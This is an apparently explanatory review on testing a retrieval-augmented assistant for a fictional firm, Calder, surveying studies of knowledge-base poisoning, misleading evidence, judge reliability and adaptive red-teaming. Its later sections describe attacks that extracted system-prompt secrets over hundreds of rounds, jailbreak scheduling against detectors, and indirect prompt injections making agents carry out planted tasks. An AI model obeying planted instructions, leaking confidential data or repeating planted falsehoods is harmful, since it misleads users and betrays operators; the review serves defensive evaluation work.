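RARE tests how models respond when evidence is missing or hard to use, without planting false information. Its tests remove the answer from a passage, reword the passage, or supply whatever a real retriever returns. The experiments tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 6,000 of the full set's 48,322 questions about financial, economic and policy documents. GPT-4.1 behaved correctly in 64.5% of tests that altered only the question, but in 43.8% of those that altered only the documents. Seven of the nine models scored lowest when the documents were altered, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini scored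 lowest with passages from real retrievers. Zeng, Cao and colleagues nevertheless describe documents as the weakest point for every model.

A model loses points on the document score both for inventing an answer after the tests have removed the real one and for missing an answer that is still there in different words. Calder would want these mistakes counted separately, because telling the model to be more cautious should reduce the first and may increase the second.

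### Abstaining when evidence is missing, and when it is wrong

Setiawan's experiment asks the same questions with different evidence, so it can show how the evidence affects abstention. It tested Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all small models from 2024 or early 2025. The models were told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information. They answered at most 1% of questions when the answer was absent, but 41.6% when one passage supported a wrong answer. Asking them to reason about the evidence first lowered this only to 37.8%.

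Setiawan's explanation is that the instruction makes a model check whether the passages contain enough information, and a false passage does, even though the information is wrong. That seems right, and it means that an assistant that reliably responds "I found no answer" in one part of a test suite may still repeat falsehoods in another.

Still, 41.6% is a harsh score. Without any documents, the models answered only 12% of these questions correctly, so they usually lacked the knowledge to detect the falsehood. They did abstain more often on questions that required combining several facts. Setiawan suspects that the false name in those cases often clashed with the rest of the passage. If so, the models noticed the inconsistency rather than recognizing that the name was false.

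Another method compared the answer from the documents with the model's answer from memory, and abstained if the two disagreed. This cut the answer rate under false evidence to 13.3%. But when the evidence was good, it also made the models abstain on 49.8% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. At Calder it would not help with the fire question, because the method uses the documents' answer whenever the model has no confident answer from memory.

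### Retrieved, adopted, and wrong anyway

When an assistant gives a false answer in a contamination test, the contaminated passage may not be the cause. Before attributing the error to the passage, a suite should record whether the retriever returned it, whether the answer adopted its false claim, and whether the assistant would have been wrong without it. An answer that mentions the claim to warn against it doesn't count as adopting it.

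Suppose Calder's testers write 100 questions and add one false passage for each to a test copy of the knowledge base. They ask all 100 questions, remove the false passages, and ask the questions again. In the first run, the retriever returns the false passage for 60 questions, and the assistant repeats the false claim as fact in 24 of those 60 answers. In the second run, it still gets 6 of those 24 questions wrong.

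retrieval rate = 60 / 100 = 60%

adoption rate = 24 / 60 = 40%

error rate without the passage = 6 / 24 = 25%

The share of questions on which adopting the false passage made the difference is then

0.60 × 0.40 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.18, or 18%

Suppose the assistant also answered 10 of the other 40 questions wrongly in the first run, although the retriever had not returned the false passage. A tester who only counted errors would report an error rate of 34%, nearly twice the share caused by contamination.

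Each rate also suggests a different repair. If the retrieval rate is high, Calder should look at its documents and search. A high adoption rate points to a problem with the model or its instructions, and a high error rate without the passage suggests that the handbook is unclear or incomplete.

A single score doesn't show these differences. The 18% would fall to 9% if a better reranker halved the retrieval rate to 30%, or if a different model halved the adoption rate to 20%. The two resulting assistants would have the same score, but if someone uploaded a false notice that the retriever ranked first, the one with the better reranker would repeat it twice as often as the other.

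The method has limits. Testers need to repeat both runs several times, and a false passage can do harm even if the answer doesn't adopt it, for example by pushing the handbook out of the few passages the model receives.

### PoisonedRAG and the meaning of success

Research on planted falsehoods largely follows from *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024). They tested whether someone who can add a few texts to a knowledge base, but can't see the rest of it or query the model, could make an assistant give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. They used eight models, all now old, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. In one set of tests, adding five texts per question to a knowledge base of 2,681,468 genuine texts produced the chosen answer 97% of the time. The defences they tried were not enough to stop the attack.

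The model reads only the handful of texts that the retriever returns, so five planted texts can make up most of what it reads even in a database of millions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones in that handful. The 97% figure therefore mostly measures how often a model gives a false answer when most of the retrieved texts support it. Calder's single outdated notice beside a current handbook is a different and probably easier test.

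Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the assistant gave the attacker's chosen answer. Later studies have used looser rules. *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) counts a planted passage as successful if it is closer to the question than the original passage and makes the correct answer less likely. By this rule, the paper's reproduction of PoisonedRAG succeeded 89.8% of the time on one set of 100 questions. Yet GPT-4o answered 83% of those questions correctly with the planted passages, compared with 82% with clean evidence.

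Both figures can be accurate, because a passage that lowers the probability of the correct answer from 99% to 95% counts as a success under the rule but changes nothing for the user. The reproduction also did far less damage than the original results suggest, since at most 17% of the answers could have been the planted ones. A different model or a difference in the reproduction may explain this. Li and colleagues' own attack reduced accuracy on the same questions to between 45% and 68% when it had no access to the retriever.

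Many other attacks have followed. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) surveys them and sorts the defences by the stage at which they act: retrieval, reranking, generation and traceback. Traceback means finding which document caused a bad answer, so it would help Calder remove that document.

### Misleading posts that nobody planted

Most contaminated evidence at an ordinary company was not planted by an attacker. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests models on misleading text that people wrote for their own reasons. Its test set, RAGuard, has 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, which the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated, and 16,331 Reddit posts. The model has to decide whether each claim is true or false, and its instructions warn that the posts may be irrelevant or wrong.

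All eight models did worse with retrieved posts than with none. The table gives the accuracy of four of them, in percent.

| Model | No posts | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Only misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

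With real retrieval, the damage varied by model. DeepSeek R1 lost 12 percentage points with five posts, but o4-mini lost less than one, which could be chance. In RAGuard, the retriever found something misleading for 21.3% of claims when it returned one post and for 44.8% when it returned five. Retrieving more text raises the chance of finding a bad passage as well as the right one.

The much worse results in the last column probably overstate the effect. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues labelled a post misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict when it had only that post as evidence. GPT-4 could also mark a post as unrelated to its verdict, but the procedure didn't include a run without the post. GPT-4o got about a third of the claims wrong without any posts, so some "misleading" posts may belong to difficult claims. The study compares accuracy on the misleading posts with accuracy on all 2,648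 claims, but a fairer baseline would be accuracy without posts on the 788 claims that have a misleading post.

RAGuard counts any reply other than one of the permitted verdicts as an error, so a model gets no credit for abstaining. Setiawan's benchmark counts every answer to misleading evidence as a failure, even a correct one. A cautious model could therefore rank first on Setiawan's benchmark and last on RAGuard. Before using either test, Calder would have to decide whether it prefers an assistant that tries to work out the truth from poor evidence or one that declines to answer.

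### False evidence about health

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli et al., 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of good and bad evidence. It uses 49 questions about whether a treatment works, 22 on COVID-19 and 27 on general health. The researchers chose health because models receive safety training on it and the correct answers are known.

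The researchers supplied documents directly, without a search, to control what each model read. Human assessors had already classified 422 web pages as helpful and 296 as harmful, meaning that they contradicted the medical consensus. The researchers added 2,532 adversarial documents, which language models had produced in six ways to promote the wrong answer. Some were rewritten versions of harmful pages and others were new.

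Each question had three versions. The neutral one asked whether the treatment worked. In the other two, the user already leaned towards the right answer or the wrong one, for example by mentioning what their doctor had said. Six models answered: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Phi-4, Llama 3 8B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer took the correct side.

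The table shows the percentage of correct answers to neutral questions when the model received one document.

| Document supplied | General health: GPT-4.1 | General health: GPT-5 | COVID-19: GPT-4.1 | COVID-19: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful web page | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
| Harmful web page | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Rewritten harmful page | 60.7 | 55.9 | 86.0 | 90.7 |
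| New false document | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

GPT-5 answered about four in five general health questions correctly without any evidence, but almost none after reading a document written to mislead it. The documents therefore caused most of the errors. GPT-5 was no safer than GPT-4.1 on these questions, though it resisted misleading documents better on COVID-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models more thoroughly against pandemic misinformation than against, for example, the claim that toothpaste cures pimples. If so, a test suite that covers only well-known falsehoods will make an assistant look more robust than it is.

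Small differences in the table mean little. In the row without documents, one question accounts for about four percentage points. The other rows count a question once for every document attached to it, and the published error margins treat those answers as independent even though hundreds of them concern the same 27 questions. These limitations are far too small to explain the gap between 98% and 3%.

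For GPT-4.1 on general health questions, framing mattered most when there was no document. The model scored 92.5% when the user leaned towards the right answer and 66.7% when the user leaned towards the wrong one. A helpful page nearly closed the gap, with scores of 97.4% and 93.0%. With the new false documents, the scores were below 5% whatever the user believed. On COVID-19 questions without documents, GPT-4.1 scored 90.8% whichever way the user leaned, but with the new false documents it scored 31.1% when the user leaned the right way and 15.6% when the user leaned the wrong way. Amirshahi and colleagues report that users who leaned the right way always got the best answers and users who leaned the wrong way the worst, but there are exceptions. For example, with rewritten COVID-19 pages, GPT-5 did worst when the user leaned the right way.

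The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 mixed evidence, which is closer to Calder's situation. On general health questions from a user who leaned towards the correct answer, GPT-4.1 answered 1.7% correctly when it saw only a new false document. Adding a helpful page raised this to 39.1% when the page came first and 45.0% when it came second. The order made little difference, and the model still gave the wrong answer more than half the time. When eight of ten passages were helpful, GPT-4.1 usually scored above 90%.

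In another test, a ranking program chose the ten passages. Over 90% of them were adversarial, and only 13% of GPT-4.1's answers to neutral questions on general health were correct. These results don't predict what would happen with an ordinary knowledge base, because over three-quarters of the documents in this one were adversarial.

The scoring also counts an answer as correct only if it takes the correct side. The best response to conflicting evidence, laying out the disagreement and advising the user to see a doctor, would get no credit unless the assistant also took the correct side.

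### How little is known about current models

Few published tests have exposed the models of late 2026 to false or conflicting evidence. In a study from August 2026, Setiawan used small models and noted that the largest systems had not yet been tested for abstention. The newest model in the health study, GPT-5, came out in 2025.

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-5, using 4,800 false claims generated from news articles. Models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating was 1.94 without evidence. Fabricated evidence from an earlier, cruder method lowered it slightly, to 1.72, so a test using only that method would have made GPT-5 look robust. Evidence that language models had revised over several rounds raised the rating to 3.91.

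It is less clear that GPT-5 was making a mistake. Human experts judged 89.5% of the revised evidence to be credible, and the models had no true document to compare it with. Someone who reads several credible reports of an event they can't check should probably become more confident that it happened. The finding by Wan and colleagues is alarming mainly for assistants that search sources anyone can write to.

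Other work from 2026 focuses on conflicting evidence. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) reports that a plain RAG system given unreliable or contradictory evidence made unsupported claims in 68.4% of cases and abstained in only 5.2%. *ConflictScore* (2026) proposes a measure of how models handle conflicting documents. In one version of the task, the instructions ask the model to hedge and acknowledge disagreement. Another of its tasks allows only the reply "A" or "B", which gives the model no way to report a conflict, so Calder's suite should let the assistant answer in its own words.

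The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often current models guess instead of abstaining when they can't answer correctly. Its test doesn't use retrieval, so it can't show how often these models would abstain after a failed search, let alone whether they would rely on an old safety notice.

The published design closest to that notice is in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Its test set consists of invented private facts, so no model can know the answers from training. Each set of retrieved documents contains the correct answer along with plausible contradictions, some from outdated documents that aren't labelled as outdated. The test measures which answer the model commits to. This is a fair measure if dates or other details show which document is current, as they do at Calder. If nothing in the documents shows which answer is correct,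 it is better for the assistant not to commit to one.

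## Deciding whether a test was failed

An oracle that only searches for "north car park" will mark an answer as failed even if it warns staff not to go there, and any such mistakes will appear in the test results. Calder can choose from six kinds of oracle.

Exact matching searches the answer for a verbatim copy of a canary. Normalised matching does the same but ignores differences in formatting, such as spaces and punctuation. A similarity score measures how close the answer is to a confidential passage, and the answer fails if the score is above a cut-off. A language model can act as a judge, reading the question, the answer and a written rule before giving a verdict. A policy engine is an ordinary program that compares the user's role and the retrieved passages with the access table. A person can also read the answer and decide.

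| Oracle | A failure it could miss | A good answer it could flag | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | The invented salary written as "48250" instead of "£48,250" | A refusal that repeats "£48,250" because the user typed it | Copied canaries in leak and bypass tests |
| Normalised matching | "A little over forty-eight thousand" | A mention of form 48-250, which has the same digits as the salary | Leaks with altered formatting |
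| Similarity score | A one-line reply that gives only the salary | A permitted summary that resembles the salary review | Leaks of long passages |
| Language model as judge | A pay total that reveals a salary only when combined with an earlier total | The 3% rise from the handbook, mistaken for confidential pay data | Paraphrased leaks and induced hallucination |
| Policy engine | The salary review reaching an employee under the handbook's label | A passage shown to a new HR officer, if the engine's list of roles is out of date | Bypassed access |
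| Human review | The name of the company Calder hopes to buy, if the reviewer doesn't know it is secret | "The south gate", if the reviewer remembers only the old assembly point | Disputed cases of all three failures |

Gwerder's thesis found that exact and semantic checks make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both. Exact matching is a particularly poor choice as the only oracle if the assistant's output filter uses the same match, because the oracle will miss the same leaks as the filter.

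### Why most flags can be wrong

An oracle's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes. Suppose Calder runs 1,000 leak tests, 10 of which produce real leaks, and uses a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real leaks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe answers | about 20 | about 970 | 990 |
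| Total | about 29 | about 971 | 1,000 |

About 20 of the 29 flags are false, even though the judge is right in 98% of the tests. An oracle that passed every answer would be right in 99% but find no leaks. Percentage agreement with people, which studies of judges usually report, is therefore a poor measure of how well a judge detects rare failures. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, is more informative. It is 0 for the oracle that passes everything and about 0.46 for Calder's judge. But kappa doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly missed leaks or false alarms.

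### Estimating the true rate

The observed rate of flags combines the leaks that the judge catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The paper treats a correct answer as the positive result, so its "sensitivity" is specificity in a leak test. For Calder, the formula gives (0.0288 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01, the true rate of 1%.

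The formula works best when the thing being counted is fairly common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on whether 65,704 pairs of comments from scientific reviews were similar. The correction used two rates measured on 164 hand-labelled pairs, where the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones.

A sample of 94 would be far too small for Calder. If its judge's specificity were really 99% instead of 98%, the same 29 flags would imply a leak rate of 2.1%, and at 97% the formula would give a negative number. To know the specificity to within one percentage point, people would have to label about 750 safe answers. Even if Calder knew the specificity exactly, a run with 10 real leaks could easily produce anything from 20 to 38 flags by chance, and the corrected rate would then range from 0 to 2%.

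The formula also becomes unreliable if the judge is poor. Its denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad answers equally often. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains that the estimate becomes unstable as J approaches zero, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error.

The judge's error rates must also be the same on the labelled sample as in the test. Lee and colleagues show that the sample may contain a different proportion of failures, as long as the judge is equally likely to recognise a failure in either set. Fiedler found that error rates can differ even when only the model that wrote the answers changes. With Mistral Large judging answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Applying one set of error rates to two models can make the worse one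 look better, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. Calder would run a similar risk if it compared its assistant with and without an output filter, because the filter changes the text that the judge reads. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges become less reliable on answers produced under attack, so a labelled sample of everyday answers may not be enough for red teaming.

The correction can't help if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food-ordering assistant in commercial use. The automated check failed none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model acting as judge inside the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the check failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, and it didn't use the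 judge's scores. Calder should therefore run known leaks through the whole process and confirm that each one appears in the final report as a failure.

### What RAG-TESTER's judge got right

Maiztegui and colleagues measured only how often their judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, was right when it reported a failure. They sampled 382 of its 41,926 failure verdicts and confirmed 308, or 80.6%. Four larger language models, which could share the judge's mistakes, decided all but six of the sampled cases by majority vote. People examined only the six that the vote left unclear. The researchers didn't sample any passes, so the judge's sensitivity is unknown and nobody can apply the correction formula.

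The published figures do put an upper limit on the judge's specificity. If 19.4% of its flags were false, it wrongly flagged about 8,100 good answers. It passed 102,074 answers, so there were at most about 110,200 good ones, and it flagged at least 7.4% of them. False alarms were a minority of its flags because almost a quarter of all answers were confirmed failures. In Calder's 1,000 leak tests, a judge with the same false-alarm rate would flag about 73 safe answers and at most 10 leaks. The 80.6% precision therefore can't be assumed for a suite in which failures are rare.

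### Judges compared with people

Judges that look for leaks generally agree well with people. Agreement was 92% on 50 tasks in *AgentCIScope* (2026), 93% on 100 conversations in *PrivacyBench* (2025), and between 94% and 96% in *MuPPET* (2026), which used 103 samples from three models. These samples are small, and *AgentCIScope* gives a 95% confidence interval of 81.2% to 96.8%.

Two judges that agree with people equally often can also make opposite mistakes. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 decide whether workplace assistants had passed on confidential information. It matched the majority view of three human reviewers in 88% of cases, and 38 of the 43 disagreements were leaks that it missed. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of answers to legal questions also agreed with people 88% of the time, but it was too strict, marking 37.9% of the answers wrong when people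 marked 28.0% wrong. The paper's full table of verdicts implies a sensitivity to wrong answers of 97% and a specificity of 85%.

Fu and colleagues say their judge missed a small number of subtle cases, about 10%, but that is a share of all judgments, so the share of leaks it missed must be larger. The 43 disagreements imply about 360 judgments. If the judge flagged 27% of them, the highest leak rate reported for any assistant, it missed about 30% of the real leaks. If it flagged fewer, it missed an even larger share. The researchers are right to treat their published leak rates as a lower bound.

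*PersistBench* (2026) examined a judge that flags answers in which an assistant brings up remembered personal details where they don't belong. On 52 labelled samples, the judge caught 85% of the problem answers, and 68% of its flags were correct. Those figures are consistent with it catching 17 of 20 problem answers and wrongly flagging 8 of 32 acceptable ones, a false-alarm rate of 25%. At that rate, it would raise almost 250 false flags in Calder's suite.

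Whether a judge has made an error depends on the rule people apply. PrivacyBench counted a leak only if the assistant revealed the core details of a secret completely and explicitly, and its judge sometimes flagged partial disclosures. Under Calder's definition, which counts a rounded salary as a leak, some of those flags might have been correct.

Changing the judge can change the results too. In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested a model that sees confidential text and adjusts its answer to the user's role. Training the model for this task reduced its leak rate from 46.5% to 6.3% according to one judge, and from 51.2% to 4.5% according to another. Both results support the conclusion that training helped, but the leak rates differ enough that each should be quoted with the name of the judge.

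The results for faithfulness are similarly mixed. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to check whether sources supported a system's claims. GPT-5.2 agreed with one person on 82.4% of claims and with another on 94.1%, though the two people labelled different samples. Much of the disagreement with the first person came from 12 claims that the person accepted and GPT-5.2 rejected, apparently because it applied a stricter rule about overstatement.

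Testers also need a rule for answers on which the judge gives no verdict. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether answers matched an expected unsafe answer. The model agreed with one person on 95% of 100 examples and with another on 96%, but it returned no verdict for 5% of the 6,920 answers in the full experiment. The researchers counted these as not matching, which can only lower the measured rate of unsafe answers. Calder should record such cases separately and run the judge on them again.

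### When the wording changes

Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025), in *AdvERSEM*, tested whether rewording a claim affects how well a model judges if evidence supports it. Their program converts a claim into a graph of its meaning, edits the graph and turns it back into a sentence. Some edits, such as adding a topic, should leave the verdict unchanged, while others, such as adding "not", should reverse it.

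The researchers used these edits to make 200 claims from 20 originals and checked them by hand. GPT-4o judged about 75% correctly, compared with 83% of unaltered claims from the same collection. It was right on 90% of claims with an added topic but only 11 of the 17 with an added negation. A judge with this weakness might fail an answer that told Calder's staff not to gather in the north car park.

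GPT-4o did worst on hedges meant to reverse a claim's meaning, where it scored 50%, no better than guessing. That score may be unfair. In one example, the hedge turns a claim about a screenwriter's date of birth into a claim that the public doubts the date. Evidence about the date doesn't show whether the public doubts it, but the judge still had to choose between "supports" and "refutes".

Training on altered claims raised GPT-4o mini's average across the types of edit from 76% to 85%, while training on ordinary claims raised it only to 78%. The four models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer judges may do better.

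The study also shows why people should check the labels a model gives its own test data. GPT-4o's labels matched people's for 23 of 24 edits meant to preserve the verdict, but for only 13 of 33 meant to reverse it. Dhole and colleagues therefore revised the program's claims by hand for the final test set.

### Validating a judge on a labelled sample

Calder should first write down what counts as a failure and give the same rule to the judge and the people who label the sample. AgentCIScope credits much of its judge's accuracy to clear written privacy rules.

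The sample of answers that people label should come from the test suite and include attacks, every role and all three kinds of failure. If only 1% of answers leak, 200 answers chosen at random will contain about two leaks, too few to measure the judge's sensitivity. Calder can add more leaks by switching off its protections in the test copy. The judge's verdicts shouldn't determine which answers people label, because a sample of only flagged answers, like RAG-TESTER's, can't reveal failures the judge missed.

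At least two people should label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict. They will sometimes disagree, as Fu and colleagues' reviewers did in roughly 15% of cases. Disagreements often mean that the rule needs rewriting.

If Calder adjusts the judge's instructions to fit the labels, it needs to test the judge on fresh answers. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) used 540 hand-labelled answers to refine a judge of faithfulness and kept another 108 for evaluation. Calder should report sensitivity and specificity separately, with their uncertainty. A judge that catches 27 of 30 known leaks has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 74% to 97%. Calder should test the judge again if it switches to a new judge model or the assistant changes substantially.

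Human labels can be wrong too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people re-examined cases in which a model disagreed with a dataset's label about whether a summary contained a hallucination. They decided that the summary did contain one in 73% to 83% of these cases, depending on the dataset. Correcting the labels raised the models' measured accuracy. But the method favours the models, because nobody rechecked cases in which the models agreed with the original label and both might have been wrong.

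### When people should decide

A judge can be useful for finding leaks even if it is a poor way to measure how common they are. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human labels to correct a judge's results with using them to estimate the failure rate directly. By their formula, if 1% of answers leak, a judge that is equally accurate on leaks and safe answers must be right more than 99% of the time before correcting its results gives the more precise estimate. Calder's judge is well below that, so Calder would do better to estimate the leak rate by having people label a random sample.

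To find the leaks, people can read the 29 flagged answers instead of all 1,000. They would confirm about nine leaks, and dividing by the judge's sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 10 in total. This removes false alarms from the count, but the estimate still depends on knowing the sensitivity, and it is rough because there are so few leaks.

People should also decide cases where two oracles disagree or where the written policy leaves the answer open, such as whether a summary may give a pay range. They should read whole conversations when answers could be harmful together. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge mostly missed problems that depended on several turns. The two pay totals that reveal an engineer's salary are an example of such a problem.

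The hardest leak to find is the one among the 971 answers that the judge passed. People who read 100 of these answers at random have about a 10% chance of seeing it. The retrieval log can narrow the search, because an answer is likely to have leaked denied content only if the model received a passage containing it.

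## Fixed tests and tests that adapt

An oracle's verdicts can also guide the next attack. If the program that writes Calder's attacks receives the verdict after each attack, it can drop the attacks that failed and build on those that nearly worked. This makes the test more thorough, but also more expensive and harder to repeat.

A fixed suite sends the same attacks every time. In a generated suite, a program writes new attacks for each run without using the assistant's answers, as RAG-TESTER and Promptfoo's plugins do. An adaptive attacker is a test program that scores each of the assistant's responses and uses the result to revise its next attempt.

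| | Fixed suite | Generated suite | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, because the attacks already exist | Moderate, because a model has to write each attack | High, because one case can take hundreds of attempts |
| Repeatability | Same attacks every time, though the answers may vary | New attacks each time, unless someone saves them | Poor, because each attack depends on earlier answers |
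| Regression testing | Well suited | Suitable once saved | Unsuitable, but testers can save the successful attacks |
| Realism | Like someone trying known attacks | Like many people asking in different ways | Like one persistent person |

The categories overlap, since a generated suite becomes a fixed one once someone saves it. Fixed attacks may also come from an earlier adaptive search. *RATION* (2026), a study of access control for AI agents, tried fixed attacks from a public benchmark and a fixed attack written against its own defence. The benchmark's attacks succeeded more often, possibly because their makers had already refined them against another agent.

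### When a fixed ranking goes out of date

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) used 30 published attacks meant to make a model answer harmful requests, with up to five attempts per request. The simplest test always used the five attacks with the best record in earlier tests. The others started from the same record but adjusted the choice of attacks using feedback from earlier requests, a language model's assessment of which attack suited the request, or both. The target was GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, first alone and then with a detector for harmful content. The table gives the percentage of requests for which an attack succeeded.

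| How the test chose its attacks | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Past record | 77.0 | 19.0 |
| Past record and feedback | 77.6 | 25.4 |
| Past record and a model's view | 79.0 | 28.0 |
| All three | 79.8 | 34.6 |

Feedback made almost no difference without the detector, but it helped once the detector was installed and the old record became a poor guide to which attacks would succeed. A company that reran its five best attacks after installing the detector would see their success rate fall from 77% to 19%. It would overestimate the detector, because a better choice from the same 30 attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time.

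On the unprotected model, adapting the tests by having a language model choose attacks used about 12,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per request, compared with 2,400 to 3,500 for the attacks themselves. Caching made most of the 12,000 tokens cheaper. Adapting also made results depend on the order of the requests. When attacks were chosen using feedback but not a language model's view, the success rate varied by 2 to 8 percentage points between orderings, so a small change from one run to the next might not be meaningful.

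### Campaigns of up to 500 rounds

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested what a persistent attacker can achieve. The researchers, from the security company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, planted three secrets in an assistant's system prompt, including a database access ID. An attacker program sent ten messages per round and used their scores to revise them for the next. Both the attacker and the assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, with its safety filters off.

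A response scored 0.30 for each secret it contained word for word, 0.10 for the assistant's name, and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the prompt. A defence failed when a response scored at least 0.9, the total for all three secrets. The researchers tried nine configurations in campaigns of 25 to 500 rounds.

| Configuration | Result |
|---|---|
| No defence | Failed at round 9 |
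| Screening of the user's message, by pattern rules and a second model | Failed at round 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal credentials | Failed at round 49 |
| Markers telling the model to treat the user's text as data | Failed at round 84 |
| Instructions ranking the operator above the user | Failed at round 247 |
| Security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt | Failed at round 277 |
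| All five of these defences | No complete secret in 500 rounds |
| Output filter | No leak in three campaigns of 500 rounds |
| All five defences and the output filter | No leak in three campaigns of 500 rounds |

The four defences that relied on the model's compliance failed between rounds 49 and 277. Message screening, which checked messages before they reached the model, failed even sooner.

Results looked very different in short tests. In 25 rounds, the defence with rules at both ends of the prompt had one minor leak in 250 attacks. Scores typically stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped, so early scores did little to predict later leaks. Deep and colleagues caution against relying on fewer than 50 to 100 rounds, but two of their defences would have survived 200. The pass mark was also lenient by Calder's standards, since an assistant could reveal two secrets and still score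 below 0.9.

The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the filtered configurations. Six campaigns of 5,000 attacks total 30,000, so 15,000 is probably the number of attacks on each configuration.

That zero is partly due to the test's design. The filter and the scorer both checked for text copied from the system prompt, so a reworded or encoded secret could have passed both undetected, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Because the filter made every attack score zero, the attacker also had little to learn from. The result is good evidence that a filter outside the model can stop exact copies of known secrets, whatever the user writes, but much weaker evidence that no information escaped.

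The secrets were also in the system prompt, so they were in the model's context during every attack, whereas a document assistant has to retrieve them first. Qi and colleagues describe an extraction query as having one part that steers the search and another that gets the model to repeat what the search returned. To obtain a whole collection, an attacker must vary the first part over many rounds. At Calder, a working permission filter would stop an employee from retrieving the salary review however long the campaign lasted. An output filter would be harder to set up than in the experiment, because HR officers are entitled to a summary of the review and Calder therefore can't block every phrase in it.

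Swept AI sells this kind of testing and the paper recommends its product, which is a reason to compare the paper's claims with its data. The abstract overstates one result by saying that only output filtering held. The other five defences together protected all three secrets through 5,000 attacks. Something leaked in 23 of those attacks, but the highest score was 0.10, and leaking even one secret would have scored 0.30. This was a single campaign, which counts as one trial because each round built on the last, so the result may have been luck. Still, the combination did much better than any of the five alone.

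Deep and colleagues also ran the configuration without defences on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with default safety settings. Both leaked all three secrets, GPT-5.4 within 10 rounds and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by round 300. These runs lacked the added instructions never to reveal credentials. Each model also attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have taken longer because it was better at resisting or worse at attacking.

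### Both kinds of attack on the same defences

Deep and colleagues didn't run fixed attacks for comparison. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences for AI agents against both fixed and adaptive attacks in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, like the line that someone at Calder might add to the safety notice. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted task.

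For each defence, the researchers took the success rate of the most effective attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the average of these rates across the seven defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The table also shows the average success rate of all the attacks, calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Qwen3-4B | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
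| Cases tested | 420 | 40 |
| No defence, average attack | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Seven defences, average attack | 12.9% | 23.9% |
| Seven defences, most effective attack on each | 21.7% | 41.8% |

The last row exaggerates the difference. Adaptive attacks were too expensive to run on all 420 cases, so He and colleagues used 40, chosen because a fixed attack already worked on the undefended model. Picking the highest of several results from such a small sample also tends to inflate the figure.

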